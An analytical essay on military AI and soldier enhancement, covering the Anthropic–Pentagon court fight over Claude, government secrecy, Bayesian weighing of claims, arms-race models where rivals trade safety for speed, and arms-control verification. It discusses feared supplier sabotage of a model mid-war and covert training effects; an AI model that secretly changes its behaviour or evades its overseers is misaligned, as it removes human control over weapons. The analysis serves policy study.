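Anthropic supplied this evidence itself, but the Pentagon, which was best able to contradict it, did not. The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not check whether the Pentagon was complying. If Claude helped to choose a target in Iran, the company might not know. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but he based that judgement on the company's own training and tests, not on battlefield records.

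After deployment, Anthropic learns only what people choose to tell it, and asking them can count against the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat.

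Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the two bans. The company would then have learned about a particular operation while it was under way, so a commander would understandably object. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

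The Pentagon mainly feared sabotage, and Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the government's first reply in court called it an "unacceptable risk" that the company might act if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. This theory does not fit the evidence, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts. It would not know when soldiers had crossed its lines, and it could not reach the model if it did. The government later backed away from the claim of hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

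Future versions are a better reason for concern, because Anthropic trains each new model and the military will want the new ones. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit became the second court to accept this argument. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military can test how a new model behaves, but no test covers every situation, and no one can yet reliably tell from a model's internal workings how it was trained.

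The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. In August Lin struck down one designation and ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company had said. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

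Whoever wins, the Pentagon can't tell exactly what Anthropic's training has done to Claude, and Anthropic can't fully check what the Pentagon does with it. Outsiders therefore can't rely on a company's denial that its model helped to kill someone, even if everyone who works there is honest. A contract for "any lawful use" makes the problem slightly worse, because the supplier can no longer complain that a lawful use broke the agreement.

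### What governments show and what they hide

Governments also reveal some weapons on purpose. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off for capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. If a country reveals such a capability, its enemy may find a way to counter it, but the enemy can't be deterred by a capability it doesn't know about.

Earlier scholars mostly thought that countries had little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry can change that. A country is more likely to reveal a capability if it has another way to do the same job, because it then loses less if the enemy responds, or if it doubts that the enemy can respond at all. In 1986, for example, the US Navy published a strategy that included hunting Soviet submarines early in a war, but not how it tracked them. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*,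 discuss the further risk that the technology will spread.

On this reasoning, a country can safely parade an autonomous aircraft but should hide the software that recognises targets. An enemy can do little with footage of the aircraft, but if it learned which features the software uses to recognise a tank, it could change the camouflage on its own tanks within weeks.

The theory is harder to apply to human enhancement. An enemy can't easily counter a pill that keeps soldiers awake, which is a reason to reveal it, but could copy it, which is a reason to keep it secret. Governments also hide enhancement because it embarrasses them. The RAF officer who avoided the word "drug" in 1939 worried about propaganda rather than countermeasures.

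A display may even be a sign of weakness. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* lists making up for weaknesses on the battlefield as one reason to reveal a secret capability during a crisis. That is another reason not to read much into China's films of armed robot dogs.

These choices bias the public record. Outsiders see more machines than software, more successful demonstrations than failed ones, and more American failures than Chinese ones. The IVAS headset looks worse than any Chinese headset largely because American testers and auditors wrote about it, and nobody in China publishes the equivalent. Chinese specialists complained about the PLA's sensors and data in their own journals, so the small number of known Chinese failures does not show that the PLA was good at buying technology.

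Military research is also more open at some times than at others. The DARPA research that Garreau described looks richer and stranger than what followed, but part of the difference may come from his unusual access as a journalist rather than from the science.

### How far a claim should move a reader

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence is worth. It multiplies the odds that something is true by a ratio:

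odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if it is true ÷ chance of seeing the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret programme to enhance its soldiers. All the numbers in this example are invented. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111.

Suppose a senior official in a rival country now announces that the programme exists. There is a 60% chance that the official would say so if it were true, but the official also wants a bigger budget and would have a 50% chance of saying so if it were false. The ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.133, a probability of 11.8%. The announcement should hardly change the reader's mind, even if it dominates the news for a week.

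The table compares that claim with three other pieces of evidence, each starting from 10%.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance of seeing it if the programme exists | Chance of seeing it if not | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim the official might well make anyway | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| A claim the official would rarely make if it were false | 60% | 6% | 10 | 52.6% |
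| No trace of a large programme that would be hard to hide | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| No trace of a small, well-hidden programme | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |

The official is equally likely to report a real programme in each of the first two rows. The second claim is stronger because the official would seldom make it without good reason. For the same reason, a statement deserves more weight if it hurts the speaker's own case or if others can check and punish it. Likewise, a foreign ministry's denial provides almost no evidence if the ministry would deny a real programme as firmly as an imaginary one.

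Readers often give repeated claims too much weight. If three officials each make a claim with a likelihood ratio of 10, and each has separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the reader's estimate rises from 10% to 99%. If all three read the same intelligence report, their claims count as one, and the estimate should rise only to about 53%. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies. John Ratcliffe and Mark Warner have both warned about enhanced Chinese soldiers, but they may have seen much of the same secret material.

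Anthropic's lawyers made an argument of this kind in their brief. They wrote that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then betrayed the Pentagon, instead of refusing in public. A public refusal is much more likely from a company that objects to the terms than from one that is plotting, so it is evidence against sabotage. It does not rule sabotage out, since a company could be sincere today and change its mind later.

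A lack of traces is evidence that a programme doesn't exist only if the programme would probably have left some and somebody has looked for them. A force of thousands of gene-edited soldiers would need laboratories, doctors, suppliers and years of medical care. Some of the people involved would publish papers, apply for patents, fall ill or talk. Journalists and analysts have searched for years and found no such traces, which is fairly strong evidence that no such force exists. A trial of a new stimulant on thirty pilots might leave nothing that outsiders could find, so a lack of traces is very little evidence that it didn't take place.

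Outsiders can easily overestimate how visible a programme would be. MKULTRA stayed secret for 22 years although 80 institutions took part, and the CIA destroyed most of its files. Anyone who put the chance of a leak at 80% would have been too confident. The inputs to Bayes' rule are judgements, and sensible people can choose different ones, but writing them down shows what they disagree about.

### What a risk assessment needs, and the case for secrecy

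To judge whether an enhanced soldier or an AI weapon is dangerous, people need to know whether it exists and how it fails. The public record on this is uneven.

| What an assessor needs | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Some American results, such as the IVAS shooting trials and figures from 2024 for Maven | Current error rates for Maven, Germany's attack drones and nearly everything the PLA uses |
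| Test conditions | The place and length of the IVAS trial, and the purpose of Germany's warhead tests | How jamming and deception affected results, and independent accounts of Chinese tests |
| Human oversight | Written policies, and officials' assurances that people make the final decision | How long people spend on each decision and how often they reject the software's advice |
| Accidents | Cases that journalists uncovered, such as the strike on the school in Minab | A full count from any of the governments |
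| Consent of test subjects | Ethical principles, older files and published medical trials | Consent records for recent secret trials, if there were any |

An outsider can therefore judge the IVAS headset fairly well and the Maven system only in part, but has almost no evidence for assessing Norinco's P60 vehicle or a Chinese trial of enhancement drugs. The human oversight row may be the most misleading, because the written rules are easy to find and look reassuring.

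Governments have good reasons to withhold some of this information. An enemy that knew how accurately Maven recognises tanks in each kind of weather would know when to move its own. Volunteers in medical trials also have a right to keep their records private.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that an enemy can work out a secret by combining many small releases. A list of suppliers, a power requirement and a delivery date might each look dull, but together they could identify a new weapon and when it will be ready. An official who withholds a dull document is therefore not necessarily covering up a scandal. Wallin also saw a drawback to too much secrecy, because allies who fight together need to share information quickly.

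These arguments are strong for technical weaknesses but much weaker for the other items in the table. An enemy would gain little from knowing how many accidents a weapon caused last year, or whether an ethics board had approved a drug trial, so governments could publish such facts, perhaps after a delay.

The best available compromise on technical details is to let independent people with security clearances examine everything and publish what they safely can. The public learned from the IVAS trial that soldiers shot worse with the headset, without learning how to jam it. But this only works if the testers have enough time, data and expertise to find the faults. According to GAO, the American testing office had about half as many authorised civilian posts in January 2026 as before the cuts.

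## Whether this is an arms race, and whether secrecy makes it more dangerous

Human enhancement is not an arms race by the usual definition, because there is no sign that any country has spent heavily on it. Military AI comes closer, because the Pentagon has asked for money at a rate typical of an arms race, but Congress has not provided most of it, and China's spending is unknown. Hiding how strong a country is can make some races safer and others more dangerous, while hiding accidents nearly always adds to the danger.

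### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in a way that outsiders can test against budgets. Two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they do so in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it is above 10% and can reach 25%.

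*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) used this definition to argue that military AI was not an arms race. Paul Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He cited an estimate that the United States put $5 billion into AI-related defence research in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In October 2025 he still put AI's share at roughly 1%, according to a summary by his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition" that the country making better use of the technology will win.

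The Pentagon has since requested about five and a half times as much for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons in 2027 as it requested for autonomous systems alone the year before. Growth that fast would look like a race, but Congress seems unlikely to fund most of the increase. Wallace's test also applies to a country's whole military budget, not one part of it. China has announced military budget increases of about 7% a year since 2022, before inflation, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. It publishes no figure for military AI spending, so outsiders can't tell whether that part of its budget is growing much faster.

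Whether this counts as an arms race also depends on why spending is rising. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. They use it to argue for measures such as military partnerships and lighter regulation. Some American spending may be due more to this lobbying than to China's actions. The lobbying doesn't prove that the race is imaginary, because companies can also exploit a real rivalry.

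### Whether AI is more like electricity

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Scharre have both compared AI to electricity. On this view, AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, useful in almost every industry, and a country gains most by spreading it through its economy and its army. Scharre's example is the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. Britain and Germany gained military power as well as wealth.

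The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge raises the same objection, calling the arms race a stubborn metaphor for something obviously much broader. Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon official, also argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the Trump administration is wrong to treat AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. These objections don't make AI less important in war. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggest in *Engines of Power* that steam, electricity and the computer may have changed armies more than narrower inventions such as the aircraft carrier.

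The comparison is right about AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether there is an arms race in AI weapons. Steam was a general-purpose technology too, and Britain and Germany still raced to build steam-driven battleships before the First World War. A factory can turn out drones that choose their own targets, and two countries could race to have more of them.

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) is more urgent, warning that AI, drones and robots could rapidly shift the balance of power towards China unless the United States and Europe change course. It treats the wars in Ukraine and Iran as an early glimpse of this shift. This is a forecast, and the Chinese specialists who complained about poor sensors and missing data would probably have thought it overrated China. But a country could lose its lead this way even if no country's budget ever met Wallace's definition of an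 arms race.

### Who has reacted to whom

Budgets show how fast countries are arming but not what they are responding to. The clearest American reaction to China is the Replicator drone programme, expressly meant to offset China's advantage in numbers.

In a weaker example, The New York Times in April 2026 linked the Beijing parade of September 2025 to an early start of drone production at Anduril, which took over the Army's headset. Anduril's Ohio factory is to build 50 Fury aircraft a year at first and later 150, according to Robotics Press' *US legislative failures are giving China a strategic edge, Anduril exec says*. The Fury is an uncrewed jet that flies beside piloted fighters, and China paraded aircraft of the same kind.

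But Anduril had announced the factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and the US Air Force had picked the Fury for development in 2024, so the parade did not start the work, though it may have sped it up. Anduril also had a commercial reason to begin early, because investors doubted whether a young company could move from prototypes to mass production.

Other purchases, such as Germany's attack drones, are more a response to Russia and the war in Ukraine than to China. The Pentagon and the PLA have both drawn lessons from that war, so some of their similar choices may not be reactions to each other.

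In human enhancement, countries have reacted to each other mostly in reports, and an arms race also requires programmes. Chinese, American and French advisers have all pointed to foreign research or the risk of falling behind, but no government has published an enhancement budget that grew in response to a rival's.

### The security dilemma

Countries can make each other less safe without being in an arms race. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that it exists when many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. Suppose China builds drones to keep American ships away from its coast. The United States sees a threat to Taiwan and builds its own drones, which China sees as a threat to itself. Both governments may believe they are only defending themselves.

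Making a rival less secure can make sense, as the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out, because it may deter an attack. It is a mistake when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Scharre mainly worries that competing to act faster will have this result. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that could make them faster, "even if they're bad". An army that wanted to keep people in charge might feel forced to let machines decide too.

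Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the result could be a "flash war", similar to the flash crashes in which trading software has made market prices plunge within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically, but there is no way to pause a war like that. He expects machine-speed fighting to take decades to arrive. The pressure already exists on a smaller scale, since an officer using Maven may have little time to approve each target.

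Fear of a rival can also make governments less careful before a war starts. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states would normally want to review an AI weapon thoroughly before using it, because they want to control it, but the security dilemma can make them less willing to do so. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, which treated delay as the bigger risk, fits this pattern.

### The missile gap

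The best-known case of a country overestimating its rival's weapons is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four, compared with 40 of their own.

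*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the episode to show how secrecy can backfire. Khrushchev hoped that a frightened United States would give in to Soviet demands, but it hurried to build missiles instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by giving Washington credible evidence of how many missiles it really had.

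American secrecy helped to prolong the mistaken belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. This left John F. Kennedy free to campaign on the gap in 1960.

Fear explains only part of what followed. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built the great majority of them after learning that it was ahead. Once a programme has factories, budgets and supporters, correcting the original error may not stop it. MKULTRA also continued after the fear that started it had passed.

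### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a small mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, in which speed comes at the expense of safety. They thought the model could also describe other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its machine, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

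A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that enmity is 1 and that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2 below the laggard's capability. The laggard could then win by setting its own safety just under 0.2. It would accept the resulting chance of disaster, above 80%, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the laggard cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

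The general rule given by Armstrong and colleagues produces the same answer. If Δ is the size of the lead, the leader's safety is:

s = Δ / e

With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety (s) is 0.3. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the probability of disaster to 0.4, so in this model halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead.

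### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

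In the model, suppose each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster (full enmity), and capability matters much more than skimping on safety in deciding who wins (a high µ). The danger then rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. Teams that know each other's capabilities cut corners whenever they are closely matched, which happens more often than both being weak.

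Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but they later mention an exception, shown in the bottom row. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. The danger is still lowest when no team knows even its own strength, but that is not a realistic policy, since a defence ministry usually has some idea of what its own laboratories can do.

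Extra competitors usually increase the risks. If a third team joins the race with full enmity and µ = 2, the three risks rise to 33%, 50% and 53%.

### What changes when luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues built a later version in which a lead only improves the odds. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ after paying for safety, the first state's chance of winning is:

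P = exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10.

In this version, openness is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability. A state that sees it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and its rival can relax. Openness becomes more dangerous only when small leads are very decisive. In the main example, this happens at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore a special case in which any lead guarantees victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also found that a laggard often holds back, and does not use a risky technology before catching up unless it is both very hostile and fairly capable.

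Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that a close rival was ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. These cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

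The missile gap fits the model less well. States in the model may be unsure about a rival, but they know the true range of possibilities and can't be tricked by a boast, whereas Americans in 1957 were badly wrong about that range. A model without false beliefs will understate the effects of secrecy, because both the country that owns a hidden programme and officials in the country that fears it can exaggerate what it has achieved.

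### Where the models fail to fit armies

Both models end when somebody wins. That may suit a race for the first atomic bomb or the first machine able to outthink every human, but armies keep replacing their weapons. If China fielded a better drone swarm in 2028, the United States would still be buying drones in 2029. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that states developing a new fighter jet or tank would have little reason to cut corners, because coming second does them little harm. Most of the equipment in this competition, from smart glasses to attack drones, is of that kind.

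The models are also built so that safety always slows a team down, but reliability is often part of a weapon's performance. The drone boat that stalled in a Navy test gave the United States no advantage over China. Soldiers suffer when their equipment fails, so an army has reason to test it even in a race. That reason is weaker when the people harmed are outsiders, as at the school in Minab.

In the models, a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A headset that makes soldiers sick, however, hurts only the army that bought it. Nuclear warning software is one of the few military uses of AI that the models describe fairly well, because an error in it could hurt everyone.

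Militaries also cut corners when no rival is pressing them. When the Pentagon was developing the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, it ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later contributed to a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. Scharre reports that the programme's manager blamed the skipped tests on a funding deadline. An arms race would add to such pressure.

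### Secrecy about strength and secrecy about accidents

In these models, information means knowledge of how capable each side is. Neither model includes knowledge of how the technology goes wrong, and the case for keeping that knowledge secret is much weaker.

Suppose American testers find that an image-recognition program mistakes school buses for missile launchers in low sunlight. If the Pentagon published the program's overall accuracy, China might discover that it was close behind and start to rush, as the models predict. The Pentagon could instead publish only the type of error and a way to test for it. Chinese engineers could then look for the same fault in their own software without learning who was ahead. Fewer civilians might die, and neither side would have to slow down much.

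The distinction is not always so clear. An enemy that knew about the fault might park its launchers among buses, so a government would want to fix the fault before disclosing it. Frequent accidents can also reveal that a programme is in trouble. But accident reports become less sensitive once engineers have made repairs, while information about a country's real strength can stay sensitive for years.

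Hiding an accident can put more people in danger even within one government, as the CIA's silence towards the Army about Frank Olson's death showed. Rival governments learn even less from each other's mistakes.

Scharre suggests that governments should be open about how they test military AI, even if they keep technical details secret, and spend visibly on testing, because spending is more convincing than statements. The United States has lately done the opposite, cutting its testing office and taking the office's old reports off its website. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington now cares more about speed. Secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach because it undermines trust, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote.

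### What governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable because it came from the two main rivals, but it was only political and provided for no inspections. It also covered only the decision, not the information used to make it.

That gap matters because of a 1983 incident in which a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A person made the judgement, as Biden and Xi would want, but only because he distrusted the machine. An officer who had learned to trust an AI warning system might formally remain in control and still pass on a false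 alarm.

In February 2026, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, produced a broader set of principles. Its declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged testing and the exchange of information about oversight. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that the United States and China did not. The United States had backed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. The week after the Spanish summit, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published "Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation" with the Council on Foreign Relations.

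The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons were more detailed but had much the same result. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted a new law. The talks failed on 21 November 2026 after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

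The conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames the United States.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Its members last agreed on new limits on weapons in the mid-1990s, when they banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely. States that want a faster result could negotiate outside the convention, as they did over landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it might still stigmatise the weapons, but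 it would not bind the countries with the largest programmes.

### What inspectors could check

Arms-control treaties have worked best for things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and submarines. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply this approach to AI, because countries compete over computing power, factories and talent rather than numbers of weapons. It also suspects that China, which it considers behind in several critical areas, would gain from slowing everyone else down. The objection is persuasive for AI in general but weaker for particular weapons, some of which are large and easy to see.

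Inspectors could count uncrewed fighter jets fairly reliably, because few factories can build them and they need airfields that satellites can photograph. Small drones are much harder to count, because their makers often use civilian parts and a workshop that builds them can look like any other light industry.

Counting weapons also doesn't show how autonomous they are, which is what a treaty on autonomy would try to control. Depending on its software, the same drone can choose its own target or wait for an operator to choose one, so an inspector who approved it could not be sure what it would do after an update. Scharre makes a related point about the balance of power, that a general can count a rival's tanks but would find it very hard to tell whose swarming software is better without fighting a war.

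Governments could let inspectors examine a weapon's software and record a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. They could later check whether drones in a depot carried the same version. But few armies would hand over software that an enemy might study to learn how to fool it, and the check would not cover drones that the inspectors never saw. More modestly, each weapon could keep a sealed record of when a person approved a strike. Investigators could use the record after an accident, if the army that owned the weapon agreed to release it.

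Counting computer chips is more promising, because training a leading AI model takes a very large number of them, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A count might help to verify a limit on the most powerful models. It would not help with a drone's targeting software, which runs on small chips, or with a laboratory that only runs a downloaded model.

Enhanced people would be even harder to inspect, except for those with implants, which show up on a scan. Blood and urine tests can detect many drugs, as they do in sport, but often only for a few days, and a soldier who tests positive may have a prescription. Gene editing could be almost impossible to prove without a sample from before the treatment. Some people are born without a working copy of CCR5, the gene that He Jiankui tried to disable, so a soldier who lacks one has not necessarily been edited.

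Any such inspection would also require soldiers to give their DNA to foreigners. American senators already object to a Chinese company collecting Americans' DNA, and they would be very unlikely to agree to send Beijing samples from the special forces. Governments could more easily let outside doctors check that volunteers in military trials had given informed consent. This would protect the volunteers while revealing very little to a rival about how strong the volunteers had become.
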